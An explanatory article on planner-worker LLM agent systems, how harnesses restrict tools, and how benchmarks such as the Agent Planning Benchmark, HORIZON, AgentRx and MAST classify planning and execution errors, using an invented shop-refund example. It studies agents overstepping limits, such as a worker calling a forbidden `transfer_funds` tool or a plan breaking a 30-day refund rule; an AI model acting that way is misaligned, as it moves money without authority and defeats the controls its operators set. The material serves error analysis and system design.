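# Planning errors in planner-worker LLM agent systems, including calls to irrelevant or forbidden tools

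## How planners, workers and tool restrictions work

A planner-worker system is a program in which several large language models, the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, share one task. One model, the planner, divides the task into subtasks and assigns them to the other models, the workers. Each worker carries out its subtask by calling tools, which are software functions that search a database, edit a file, send an email or move money. Developers also call the planner an orchestrator or manager, and a worker an executor or subagent. They build these systems mostly for jobs too long for a single model to handle well, especially writing software.

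The models only produce text. The conventional software around them, called the harness, passes messages between them, gives each one a list of tools and runs the tool calls. A task can go wrong if the planner writes subtasks that would not together accomplish what the user asked for, or if a worker calls a tool that cannot do the job or that the rules forbid.

In this invented example, an online shop uses a planner-worker system for customer service. An employee, the user, asks it to refund order 4417 if the order is under 30 days old, and to send the customer a message. A shop rule lets the system use only the tools `lookup_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_message`. The shop's software also exposes a fourth function, `transfer_funds`, which moves money between accounts. The requirement, meaning everything the finished task must satisfy, includes the refund, the message, the 30-day limit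 and the rule on tools.

### One task from request to reply

The harness first assembles the planner's input, which normally contains a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the user's request and a description of the available workers or tools. The planner replies with subtasks, for example: look up order 4417 and report its date; refund it if it is under 30 days old; tell the customer. The harness reads this reply, starts a worker and gives it the first subtask.

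A worker usually receives much less information than the planner had. In Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, the documentation says that a subagent starts with an empty context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at one time). It then receives its own system prompt, some facts about the working environment and the main model's summary of the task. It doesn't receive the earlier conversation or the files that the main model has already read. Most subagents also load files of standing project instructions, but two built-in types skip them, and for those Anthropic advises users to restate any rule the worker needs. The exception is a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation.

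When the shop employee types a rule to the planner, the rule reaches the refund worker only if the planner copies it into the subtask, or if the developer has also put it in the worker's prompt or built it into the harness.

The worker calls its tool, reads the result and writes a report. In Claude Code, only this report goes back to the main model, while the search results and file contents stay in the worker's context. The harness adds a header that marks the report as a subagent's output and states that any instructions or claims of approval inside it do not carry the user's authority. The planner reads the report and either assigns more work or answers the user. By default, a Claude Code subagent can also start its own subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation, with a new summary at each handover.

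### Tool descriptions and tool calls

A model learns of a tool through a short definition. Here is one for the invented shop, in the format that OpenAI's current guide to function calling (its other name for tool calling) sets out:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "lookup_order",
  "description": "Returns the date, price and customer of one order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
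    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the function, the description gives its purpose, and the parameters list the information it needs. To use the tool, the worker produces a structured request, the tool call:

```json
{"name": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}
```

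Nothing has happened in the shop's database at this point. OpenAI describes a five-step loop: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the matching code, the application sends the output back, and the model answers or makes further calls. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes the same loop, except that Anthropic's own servers run certain tools, such as web search.

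OpenAI says its software inserts function definitions into the system message, where they count against the context limit and the customer pays for them as input. The definitions don't include the function's code, so the model has to choose a function based on its name and a few sentences of description. OpenAI therefore suggests an "intern test", which asks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model gets. It also advises developers to aim for fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

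OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes a tool call's arguments match the declared format, but the values can still be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of a weather tool that requires a location. If a user asks about the weather without naming a place, a Claude model may ask for one or fill in New York. OpenAI advises keeping such choices away from the model where possible. For instance, if the application already has the order number, the developer can offer a refund function with no parameters and have the code supply the number.

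### Three ways to restrict tools

The simplest restriction is a sentence in the prompt. The shop's developer could write "Use only lookup_order, issue_refund and send_message" in the worker's instructions. OpenAI recommends stating in the system prompt when to use each function and when not to. A prompt instruction can express almost any condition, including ones that no programmer has coded, but it leaves `transfer_funds` callable and relies on the model to comply.

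A developer can instead shorten the list of tools that the harness supplies. If the list omits `transfer_funds`, the worker has no description of that tool to act on. Claude Code supports an allowlist, which names the tools a subagent may have, and a denylist, which names the tools to remove. If a tool appears on both, Claude Code removes it. When a subagent runs in the background, Claude Code also removes some built-in tools, even if the developer listed them, and reports an error only if no tools remain on the list.

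OpenAI offers a variant that keeps all the tool definitions in the prompt but uses a setting called `allowed_tools` to limit which tools the model can call. This is meant to reduce cost, since keeping the list unchanged lets the provider reuse text it has already processed.

The remaining method is for the harness to check each tool call before running it. If the worker calls `transfer_funds`, the harness compares that name with the permitted ones. If the name is not among them, the harness does not run the function and returns a refusal as text. The same kind of check also catches calls to tools that the harness never supplied, and OpenAI's sample code raises an error in that case.

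Checks can be more precise than lists because they can examine a tool call's arguments. Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a subagent that may read a database but not change it. The subagent accesses the database through Bash, a general tool for running commands, so removing Bash from its list would also stop it from reading. Instead, a script inspects each command before it runs. If the command would write to the database, Claude Code blocks it and the subagent receives the message "Blocked: Only SELECT queries are allowed". Similarly, the shop's harness could look up the order's age before running `issue_refund`.

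Some harnesses send doubtful tool calls to a person for approval. Claude Code passes a background subagent's permission requests to the user's main session. Messages from other agents don't count as the user's approval, so a planner cannot authorise a call its worker isn't permitted to make. Developers can combine all of these methods.

### From plan-then-execute prompts to Cursor's agents

The design dates to 2023 and at first used a single model and no tools. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined 100 arithmetic problems that GPT-3 had attempted after being told to think step by step, and found that it had skipped a step in 12 of them. To fix this, they told the model to devise a plan first and then carry it out. Average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems rose from 70.4% to 72.9%, and to 76.7% with more detailed instructions about variables and intermediate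 results.

Two other papers from that spring separated planning from execution. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT turn a request into a list of tasks, each with a number, its arguments and the earlier tasks it depended on. ChatGPT then picked a specialised model for each task, such as one that detects objects in images, from descriptions on the public model library Hugging Face. The descriptions would not all fit in a prompt, so the software offered only the most downloaded models of the right type. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) used the names Planner and Worker. Its planner wrote out every step with its tool call before any result came in, using placeholders for the missing results. In ReAct, the usual method at the time, the model received each result before choosing its next action. With GPT-3.5, and averaged over six benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer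 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) than ReAct and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate.

In 2023, each worker was a specialised model or a single tool that the planning model had already selected, so it had little to decide. Workers today are often full language models that choose among their own tools, and a system can have many of them.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has published one of the fullest accounts. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, written by its engineer Wilson Lin in January 2026, describes an attempt to have hundreds of agents (models that work in a loop with tools) write one codebase. The first version had no planner. All agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which each had to lock before editing. They held locks too long or forgot to release them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.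 Even after the locks were replaced, the agents kept to small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts.

Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for specific areas. Workers each took a task and finished it without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge model decided whether to continue. Cursor tested the system on building a web browser from scratch, and it wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. Lin also found that different models suited different roles. GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for programming.

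Outsiders doubted the browser at first because the project's automated checks were failing and it had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, the programmer Simon Willison compiled the code and got a working window, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a commentary with the same title as Cursor's post. The browser displayed Google's home page and Willison's own site legibly and mostly correctly, with some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign near a search button.

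A month later, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* described the design Cursor had settled on. A root planner is responsible for the user's whole request and writes no code. Workers have no information about the larger system. Each works on its own copy of the code and finishes by writing a handoff that covers what it did, its concerns and any departures from the task. The harness delivers this handoff to the planner that requested the work. The system made about 10 million tool calls in a week. Cursor had told the agents to build the browser from scratch, but they brought in outside libraries that they could have written themselves. Lin attributes this to the instructions, and in a later run, instructions that listed the forbidden libraries fixed the problem.

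By July 2026 Cursor was pairing expensive planner models with cheap worker models. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* reports an experiment in which the system rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. On Cursor's new harness, all four model combinations tested eventually passed every test in a suite the agents had never seen. The run cost $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles and $1,339 with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 as worker. Lin suspects that the design works because a planner's context never fills with detail and a worker can use all of its context on one narrow piece. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it compared an old harness with a new one and both had planners and workers.

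The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor now sells fleets of agents as part of its product, but runs of this size were not typical of agents in production. The article cites a late-2025 study in which 68% of such agents completed at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Three ways the refund can fail

A run with 10 million tool calls is a hard place to study a single mistake. The shop's refund needs about three, and it can fail in each of these ways:

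- Failure A: the plan includes the date check and assigns the refund to a worker. The worker calls `transfer_funds` to pay the customer, although the rule does not allow that tool.
- Failure B: the plan tells the workers to refund order 4417 and to message the customer, and omits the 30-day check. The workers do exactly what the plan says, with permitted tools, and the refund goes out whatever the order's age.
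- Failure C: `issue_refund` is missing from the tools that the harness supplies. The system can still look up orders and send messages, and the software still exposes `transfer_funds`, but no plan that keeps to the rule can refund an order that qualifies.

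## What makes an error a planning error

In the refund example, the worker causes failure A and the plan causes failure B. Researchers disagree about which of these is a planning error, and some use the term for both. A reported rate of planning errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### A test for the plan

A logical planning error is a fault in the plan that would make the task fail, or break a rule, even if every worker did exactly what its subtask says and every tool worked as described. A reviewer can look for one by assuming both conditions hold and checking the result against the whole requirement, including the limits on how the system may do the job. Failure B's plan has such an error, because workers that followed it exactly would still refund an order of any age.

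Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) make much the same assumption in *Agent Planning Benchmark*. In one part of their benchmark, a model must write a complete plan with its tool calls. The prompt tells it to assume that all tools work perfectly, and the benchmark grades the plan without running it. In one task, a user wants to buy all the toy cars in a photograph for three nephews, plus enough extras for each to get the same number. GPT-5's plan calculated how many extra cars to buy but then worked out the price from the original number, so no worker following it could have reached the right total.

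An execution error is a fault in carrying out a sound step. If the plan is to refund order 4417 and the worker enters 4471, the plan passes the test and the worker has made an execution error. Failure A's plan also passes, but its worker did something else instead of attempting the planned step, and the call to `transfer_funds` may have been flawless in itself.

A bad plan can succeed by luck. If order 4417 turns out to be 12 days old, failure B's plan refunds an eligible order without checking its age. The plan is still wrong, because the planner didn't know the order's age when it wrote the plan and so needed one that works for any age. Sun and colleagues are stricter when they grade a single next step, and tell the grading model to count a step that might fail as an error.

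A plan can also be inefficient without being wrong, such as one that looks up the order twice but still meets the requirement. Sun and colleagues do not penalise this, and they accept any plan that would solve the task, even if it differs from their reference solution. Other researchers do count inefficiency against a plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the best plan as one with the fewest subtasks that will do the job. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists inefficient steps among its planning errors.

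Applying the test requires some knowledge of what a correct solution looks like. Sun and colleagues compared their main grading model, Gemini 3 Pro, with human annotators on 720 samples. The model and the annotators agreed on whether the answer was correct in 92% of cases when the model had a reference solution, and in 81% when it did not.

### How published classifications draw the line

The *Agent Planning Benchmark* sorts errors into six types, and one plan can contain several. The definitions vary slightly between whole-plan planning, where the model writes the complete plan before acting, and step-wise planning, where it chooses the next action after seeing earlier results.

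| Type | In a whole plan | In a next step |
|---|---|---|
| E1, goal understanding | Misunderstands what the user fundamentally wants | Departs from the current goal |
| E2, incompleteness or premature conclusion | Leaves out a required subtask | Tries to finish while necessary steps are missing |
| E3, constraint violation | Breaks an explicit limit in the request or system prompt | Breaks an explicit limit in the request, earlier steps or output format |
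| E4, logic error | Lacks a prerequisite or reasons in a circle | Needs data that no step has obtained, or ignores data already there |
| E5, tool use error | Misunderstands what a tool does or what type of data it takes | Misuses a tool or gives it wrong arguments |
| E6, hallucination | Names a nonexistent tool, states false facts or uses results not yet available | Names a nonexistent tool or refers to nonexistent data |

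Under these definitions, a step that uses a result too early counts as E6 in a whole plan but as E4 when it is a next step, so E4 and E6 counts are not comparable between the two halves of the benchmark. Failure B's plan is both E2 and E3 because it leaves out a required check and breaks an explicit limit.

The step-wise half of the benchmark also uses "planning" broadly, because it grades a model's next tool call. If an earlier plan said to use `issue_refund` and the worker called `transfer_funds` instead, the benchmark would record an E3 planning failure, even though by the test above the plan was sound and the error was the worker's.

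Wang and colleagues' benchmark, HORIZON, tests single agents on long tasks and sorts their failures into seven categories. One of these, "planning error", includes both sub-plan errors and action errors. A sub-plan error is a bad breakdown of the goal, with steps that are wrong, missing, badly ordered or inefficient. An action error is a wrong concrete action "despite having an appropriate high-level plan or sub-task in place". Failure A is therefore a planning error in HORIZON, and so is a typing mistake in a command. Anyone who reads HORIZON's total for planning errors as a count of bad plans will overestimate the number of bad plans.

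HORIZON's categories can overlap. If an agent forgets a limit the user set and plans badly as a result, it can receive both labels. Microsoft's AgentRx takes the opposite approach. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, labelled 170 failed runs by hand, giving each run one of nine labels for the step from which the agent never recovered. These three labels concern plans and requirements:

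- Instruction/Plan Adherence Failure: the agent has the right goal but departs from the required plan or policy, by skipping actions or adding them.
- Intent–Plan Misalignment: the agent produces a plan that does not match what the user wanted.
- Intent Not Supported: the user asks for something that no available tool can do.

Barke and colleagues describe misalignment in two ways, which blurs the split between bad plans and disobeyed ones. In their explanation of the categories, the agent "forms the wrong plan from the correct intent". In their checklist for applying the label, the test is whether the agent misunderstood the user's intent or constraints. In Failure B, the planner may have understood the 30-day limit and still left it out, which is misalignment under the explanation but not under the checklist. Under the checklist, adherence failure fits better because the policy required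 an action that the agent skipped, so Failures A and B would have the same label.

The annotators seem to have used the looser meaning at least once. In a run of Magentic-One, a Microsoft planner-worker system for web and file tasks, the planner tried to get missing information by email. They first labeled this misalignment because email "might not be good strategy", which criticizes the plan rather than the planner's understanding of the request. In later notes on the same run, they added that the planner misread the user's intent.

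Human annotators can still apply the AgentRx labels consistently. Three annotators reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. HORIZON's two annotators reached 0.61 on 40 runs. The runs and the labels differed, so we can't use these figures to rank the two schemes.

GPT-5 did much worse at telling misalignment from adherence failure. Barke and colleagues gave it the checklist and had it judge failed runs from a retail customer-service benchmark, three times each. Six of the runs were cases of misalignment, but GPT-5 recognised this in only 1 of its 18 judgements of those runs. It used adherence failure as a catch-all category. When it also received a log of the specific rules each run had broken, it recognised misalignment in 11 of 18.

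Of the published schemes, the Goal-Plan-Action framework by Jia and colleagues comes closest to the test above. It gives a run separate scores, including one for Plan Quality and one for Plan Adherence, so evaluators don't have to choose one label. Failure A would score well on quality and badly on adherence, and failure B the other way round.

The framework has two weaknesses for planner-worker systems. Its Tool Selection score treats the choice of tool as part of the plan, although in many systems the worker makes that choice. The framework also needs a readable plan, and Jia and colleagues dropped the plan scores for two of their three datasets because the agents did not show their plans. Even with a visible plan, the grading model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less consistent on Plan Quality than on any other score. Its agreement with itself over repeated gradings, measured by Krippendorff's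 alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.63, against an average of 0.77. Automatic rewriting of the grading prompt raised the figure to 0.81.

MAST, the best-known classification of failures in multi-agent systems, does not distinguish faults in the plan from faults in the worker. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives MAST's 14 failure modes from seven such systems. One mode, disobeying the task specification, is a failure to keep to the task's constraints or requirements. Failures A and B are both examples of this mode. In another, disobeying the role specification, an agent acts outside its assigned responsibilities, such as an analyst that starts writing code.

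Cemri and colleagues classify the two modes as system design failures. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) lists them under "Agent Execution Issues", which attributes them to the models running in the system instead of the people who built it. Jia and colleagues object that fixed lists of this kind often classify symptoms and can fail to distinguish a bad plan from bad execution.

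Newer schemes have not settled the matter. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which covers agents that keep their information private from one another, matches two of its failure modes to MAST's single mode for disobeying the task. One is "scope distortion", a fault in delegating work, and the other is "instruction over evidence", a fault in an agent's conduct. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ten failure modes, none of which is a bad plan. It does distinguish a worker that ignores its instructions from one whose action contradicts its own reasoning. In failure A, the worker's call to `transfer_funds` would be an "action mismatch" if it had reasoned that it should use `issue_refund`, but "instruction unfollowing" if it had reasoned that it should use `transfer_funds`.

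### Four kinds of wrong tool call

Researchers also group together tool calls that go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a worker's subtask is to refund order 4417, and the planner has already confirmed the date. It could make any of these calls:

- Irrelevant: it calls `send_message`. The rule allows this tool, but a message cannot move money.
- Forbidden: it calls `transfer_funds`. This would pay the customer, but the shop's rule excludes it.
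- Nonexistent: it calls `refund_customer`, a name the model has made up.
- Unnecessary: it calls `lookup_order` to check the date again. The tool works and the rule allows it, but the call adds nothing.

Some of the four kinds are easier to detect than others. The harness's check on names can be enough to catch calls to nonexistent and forbidden tools. Recognising an irrelevant tool requires understanding both the subtask and what the tool does, and recognising an unnecessary call requires knowing what the system has already done.

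Calling a nonexistent tool normally produces an error message and changes nothing, but a call to a forbidden tool may work perfectly. If the tool sends money to a customer, for example, the customer receives it, the worker reports success, and nothing in the result looks wrong.

The *Agent Planning Benchmark* labels a call to an irrelevant tool E5, a forbidden tool E3 and a nonexistent tool E6. It normally doesn't count an unnecessary call as an error. Its grading scale for next steps treats a single E5 as minor and scores it 0.6 out of 1, while an E3 or E6 scores 0.2. The label can depend on how the developer wrote the restriction. Calling `transfer_funds` is E3 if the tool is listed but the prompt forbids it, and E6 if the developer left it off the list, because the benchmark treats any unlisted tool as nonexistent.

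AgentRx makes fewer distinctions. Its adherence label covers policy breaches and extra tool calls, so it can include irrelevant, forbidden and unnecessary calls. A separate label, Invalid Invocation, covers calls with missing or malformed arguments. The Goal-Plan-Action framework puts irrelevant and forbidden tools together under Tool Selection and counts superfluous calls under its Execution Efficiency score. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and sorted the reported failures into six clusters. One cluster covers errors in calling tools and another covers failures to plan or keep to constraints, so a call to `transfer_funds` could go in either.

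The distinction between irrelevant and unnecessary calls affects how to read some published scores. In one part of their benchmark, Sun and colleagues add distractor tools, which suit the topic of the task but cannot help with it, and treat any use of one as a critical error. GPT-5's plan for a study of clownfish found outside their native range scored 1.0. When the tool list also contained a distractor that looks up species classifications, GPT-5's new plan called it at step 8 and scored 0, and the grader gave that call as the reason. An extra lookup in a reference database would not normally stop a plan from meeting its requirement, so this scoring can fail plans that would have worked.

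### Hard cases from the refund

The table applies the five main classifications to four versions of the refund. In the first three, `issue_refund` is available and the money goes out through `transfer_funds`.

| | Plan names `transfer_funds` and worker obeys | Plan says "return the money" and worker picks `transfer_funds` | Plan names `issue_refund` and worker ignores it | No permitted tool can refund |
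|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Planning Benchmark | E3 | Not covered: each step of a whole plan must name a tool | No error in the plan; E3 if graded as a next step | Planner should refuse |
| HORIZON | Sub-plan error | Action error | Action error | Ill-defined instruction |
| AgentRx | Adherence failure | Adherence failure, if the worker had the rule | Adherence failure | Intent Not Supported |
| Goal-Plan-Action | Low Tool Selection, high Plan Adherence | Low Tool Selection | Low Plan Adherence | Low Plan Quality, if the plan includes a refund |
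| MAST | Disobeys task specification | Disobeys task specification, or planner withholds information | Disobeys task specification | No matching mode |

When the plan itself names `transfer_funds`, carrying it out as written breaks the rule, so this is a logical planning error. It remains one even if the worker notices the problem and uses `issue_refund` instead. The worker has then saved the task by departing from the plan, but the Goal-Plan-Action framework would give it a low adherence score, which is a bad sign only if the plan was good.

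"Return the money" is harder to classify because a worker can follow it exactly in either a permitted or a forbidden way. If the worker's own instructions included the rule on tools, the subtask was good enough and the worker made the mistake. If only the planner had the rule, the plan is at fault because the subtask left out something the worker needed. This second case arises easily, since workers often start with little more than the planner's summary.

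AgentRx has no good label for the error when a worker never received the rule. Its adherence checklist includes whether all the required information was available at that step, and here it wasn't. Its label for under-specified requests doesn't fit either, because the shop had stated the rule and the planner failed to pass it on. MAST has a more suitable failure mode, for an agent that fails to share information others need.

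When the worker has the rule but the subtask is vague, it is still debatable whether the error is a planning error. One could argue that a careful planner should name the tool whenever a wrong choice could move money, or equally that workers that choose their own tools are useful because the planner doesn't have to spell everything out. The test doesn't settle this, because it takes the steps "as written" and that phrase allows both readings.

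The plan that names `issue_refund` is sound, and only the worker is at fault. HORIZON still classifies the worker's error as a planning error. The *Agent Planning Benchmark* does so only if it grades the call as a next step.

The test needs an extra condition when no permitted tool can issue a refund, as in failure C. Applied literally, it would classify every possible plan as a planning error, even one that tells the user the refund is impossible. It makes more sense to count an error only when the planner assigns the refund to a worker anyway.

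Sun and colleagues grade impossible tasks this way. In one task, a model has to use a web page to find a pizza restaurant, but it has no clicking tool and the instructions rule out other ways of interacting with the page. A model passes if it states that the capability is missing and stops, and fails if it invents a tool, tries an invalid workaround or claims success. This standard may be too simple for the shop, where the best plan would be to look up the order first. If the order is over 30 days old, no refund is due and the missing tool doesn't matter.

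Of the other schemes, HORIZON treats an unreachable goal as a fault in the instruction, while AgentRx attributes it to the missing tool. But the criterion in AgentRx's checklist is whether any available tool can perform the action, and `transfer_funds` can. Read literally, that would rule out the label Intent Not Supported, because the checklist does not mention tools that exist but are forbidden.

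### Why the label matters for repair

To fix failure B, the developer has to improve the planner's instructions, use a better planning model or check the plan before it runs. A more obedient worker would still carry out the faulty plan. Rewriting the plan would not fix failure A, but the developer could enforce the rule in the harness. If the worker never received the rule, the easiest fix is to copy it into each subtask.

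Sun and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to decide whether the problem is in planning or execution. A low score points to planning, while a high score combined with failed runs suggests execution. Wang and colleagues allow several labels per failure for a similar reason. If an agent planned badly because it had forgotten a constraint, they recommend software that tracks constraints rather than more training on planning examples.

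The choice of label matters more when repair is automatic. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* uses a model to screen runs for MAST's failure modes. For the refund, a repair program could not determine from the label "disobeys task specification" alone whether to change the planner or the worker. In failure C, changing either could at best produce an honest refusal. To refund an order that qualifies, someone at the shop has to supply `issue_refund` or relax the rule.

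## Subtasks that do not meet the requirement

A plan can leave out something the user asked for, break a rule, rely on information the system hasn't obtained, or give a worker a job it cannot do. Each fault needs a different repair, so it is useful to split the test for logical planning errors into four conditions, one for each fault.

### Four conditions for a sound plan

Treat a plan as a list of subtasks, s₁ to sₙ. Each subtask sᵢ has preconditions pᵢ, which are the data and facts that must exist before a worker can carry it out. It also has a promised result rᵢ, which is whatever a worker will have produced or changed after carrying it out as written. Four more symbols describe the circumstances:

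- K is what the system knows at the start, such as the order number in the refund request.
- X is the set of situations that K leaves open. The order might be 12 days old, for example, or 45.
- Bᵢ is the set of subtasks that are certain to have finished before sᵢ starts.
- Aᵢ is the set of subtasks that the worker assigned to sᵢ can carry out with the tools it has and may use.

The requirement consists of the results the user wants (G) and the limits on how the system may produce them (C). A plan meets the requirement if all four conditions hold.

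| Condition | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | G ⊆ r₁ ∪ … ∪ rₙ | The results together include everything the user wants |
| Compliance | s₁ … sᵢ obeys c, for all i, all c ∈ C and all x ∈ X | No step, taken with the steps before it, breaks a limit in any situation that may turn out to be real |
| Inputs | pᵢ ⊆ K ∪ ⋃ rⱼ (over j ∈ Bᵢ), for all i | Everything a step needs exists when the step runs |
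| Ability | sᵢ ∈ Aᵢ, for all i | Each worker can do its subtask with permitted tools |

In Failure B's plan, s₁ refunds order 4417, and s₂ messages the customer after the refund has gone through. The user wants a refund for an eligible order and a message, and the two results supply both, so coverage holds. The refund worker needs only the order number, which is in K, and the message worker needs the outcome of the refund, which s₁ supplies. Both workers have permitted tools for their jobs. The plan fails on compliance because s₁ could break the 30-day limit. K does not include the order's date, so X contains a situation in which the order is 45 days old.

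An incomplete repair can leave the plan failing a different condition. Suppose the planner rewrites s₁ as "refund order 4417 if it is under 30 days old". The plan now complies, but the order's date has become a precondition of s₁ and no step supplies it. Unless the refund worker can look up the date itself, the plan needs a third subtask that looks it up before the refund. In failure C, any plan that includes a refund fails on ability, however the planner arranges the steps.

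Under these conditions, the date check is a way to comply with a limit. A reviewer could also count it as something the plan has to deliver, as the *Agent Planning Benchmark* does, and failure B would then be a coverage failure too.

Whether a step covers a requirement depends on what the step would produce, not on its name. GPT-5's toy-car plan included a step to calculate the total price, but that step would have produced the wrong total.

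*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) cites AOP, a multi-agent planning method whose three principles are solvability, completeness and non-redundancy. Solvability is close to the ability condition, and completeness is close to coverage. Non-redundancy concerns efficiency, which the four conditions do not address.

### How often whole plans fail

The *Agent Planning Benchmark* has the most detailed counts of faulty plans. Sun and colleagues divided its 4,209 cases into five settings:

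- Whole-plan planning (1,109 cases): the model writes the complete plan before anything runs.
- Step-wise planning (900 cases): the model sees part of a run and predicts the next one, two or three actions.
- Extra tools (1,500 cases): the tool list also contains between two and ten tools that cannot help.
- Broken tools (300 cases): a tool returns an error, and the list contains a substitute.
- Unsolvable tasks (400 cases): the task is impossible as set, for instance because a tool is missing, and the model should refuse.

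The cases come from five existing collections of agent tasks and from records of real use on an online agent platform. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the tasks from four of the collections harder. One original question was how much to pay for the beer, given a photograph of a restaurant table and a menu. The harder version adds the beer's country of origin, any discount for buying several, a 10% service charge, 7% sales tax, a split among three people and an itemised receipt. The expanded tasks averaged 12.3 steps and 9.4 tools. Two of the researchers independently reviewed every whole-plan case, and a third settled disagreements.

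In the whole-plan setting, the model returns a short description of its strategy and an ordered list of tool calls, with a reason for each. Since no tool runs, the model has to describe any value that doesn't exist yet by its source, such as "the list of frames returned from Step 1". A grading model then judges whether the plan is correct, meaning logically sound, executable and able to fully achieve the task. It also records which of the six error types, E1 to E6, are present, and grades the plan from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A plan gets 0.8 for a minor fault, 0.6 if it has the right general approach but misses one key component, and 0.4 if it contains some correct steps in a broken sequence.

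Sun and colleagues tested 12 models, all released in 2024 or 2025. The table gives whole-plan results for the six proprietary models and for the best and worst of the six open ones. All columns except the grade show percentages of plans, and one plan can have several errors.

| Model | Correct | E3 constraint | E4 logic | E2 incomplete | E6 hallucination | E5 tool use | E1 goal | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
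| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 16.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 24.4 | 11.4 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 28.0 | 17.5 | 31.9 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 22.5 | 48.2 | 28.5 | 17.0 | 24.6 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
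| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 43.7 | 36.4 | 33.5 | 9.3 | 15.2 | 1.7 | 0.62 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4 | 49.7 | 45.1 | 47.9 | 15.1 | 25.6 | 7.8 | 0.49 |

Constraint violations were the most common error for 11 of the 12 models. The other, Gemini 2.5 Flash, more often left out a subtask. The strongest models rarely made some of the other errors. GPT-5 misunderstood the goal in 0.3% of its plans and left out a required subtask in 2.9%, but it broke an explicit constraint in 16.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke one in 24.4%. Failure B, in which a plan delivers what the user wants but ignores a limit, is therefore fairly typical of these models' errors.

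Such a plan can still get a good grade. GPT-4o's mean grade was 0.62, although fewer than a fifth of its plans were correct, because many of the incorrect ones had most of the right steps. In the refund example, a plan that misses only the date check might get 0.6, but it would still refund an ineligible order.

Task length hardly affected GPT-5, which planned correctly in 74% of tasks with 6 to 10 steps and 75% of those with more than 20. GPT-4o planned correctly in 36% of tasks with up to five steps but 4% of those with more than 20. The kind of task made a larger difference to constraint violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a constraint in 29% of text-only tasks, 20% of tasks with images and 7% of tasks with video, so its overall rate partly reflects the benchmark's mix of tasks.

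### The grading model's own errors

All these figures rely on Gemini 3 Pro, the main grading model. When checked against human annotators, it passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones. It passed 97% of the answers they considered correct, and 90% of the answers it passed were correct according to the annotators.

The grader, Gemini 3 Pro, was more lenient with some models than with others. In this sample, it passed 76.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, while the annotators passed 70.0%. For GPT-5, the grader passed 85.0% and the annotators 86.7%. The gap between the two models was therefore 8 percentage points according to the grader and 17 according to the annotators. Gemini 3 Pro did not obviously favour its own answers. It passed 81.7% of them, compared with the annotators' 78.3%, and its pass rates for several other models exceeded the annotators' by a wider margin.

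The error types are less certain than the verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the annotators on about 90% of the error labels, but most of the six errors are rare in strong models, so a grader could agree often just by not reporting them. Grading mistakes probably don't explain the gap between GPT-5's 16.4% for constraint violations and its 2.9% for missing subtasks. The difference between GPT-5's 16.4% and Gemini 3 Pro's 16.7% is too small to be meaningful.

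A reference solution makes the grader more accurate but could also lead it to reject good plans that differ from the reference. Any such bias is small, since Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the annotators on 93% of the 54 correct answers in the sample that differed from the reference and on 98% of the correct answers that followed it.

A plan that the grader marks wrong doesn't always lead to a failed run. Sun and colleagues also had models plan and then carry out 200 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The grader judged 35% of GPT-4o's plans correct, but GPT-4o's runs earned an average reward of 0.56 out of a maximum of 1. Either the grader was too strict or GPT-4o departed from some bad plans.

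### Planning failures in running systems

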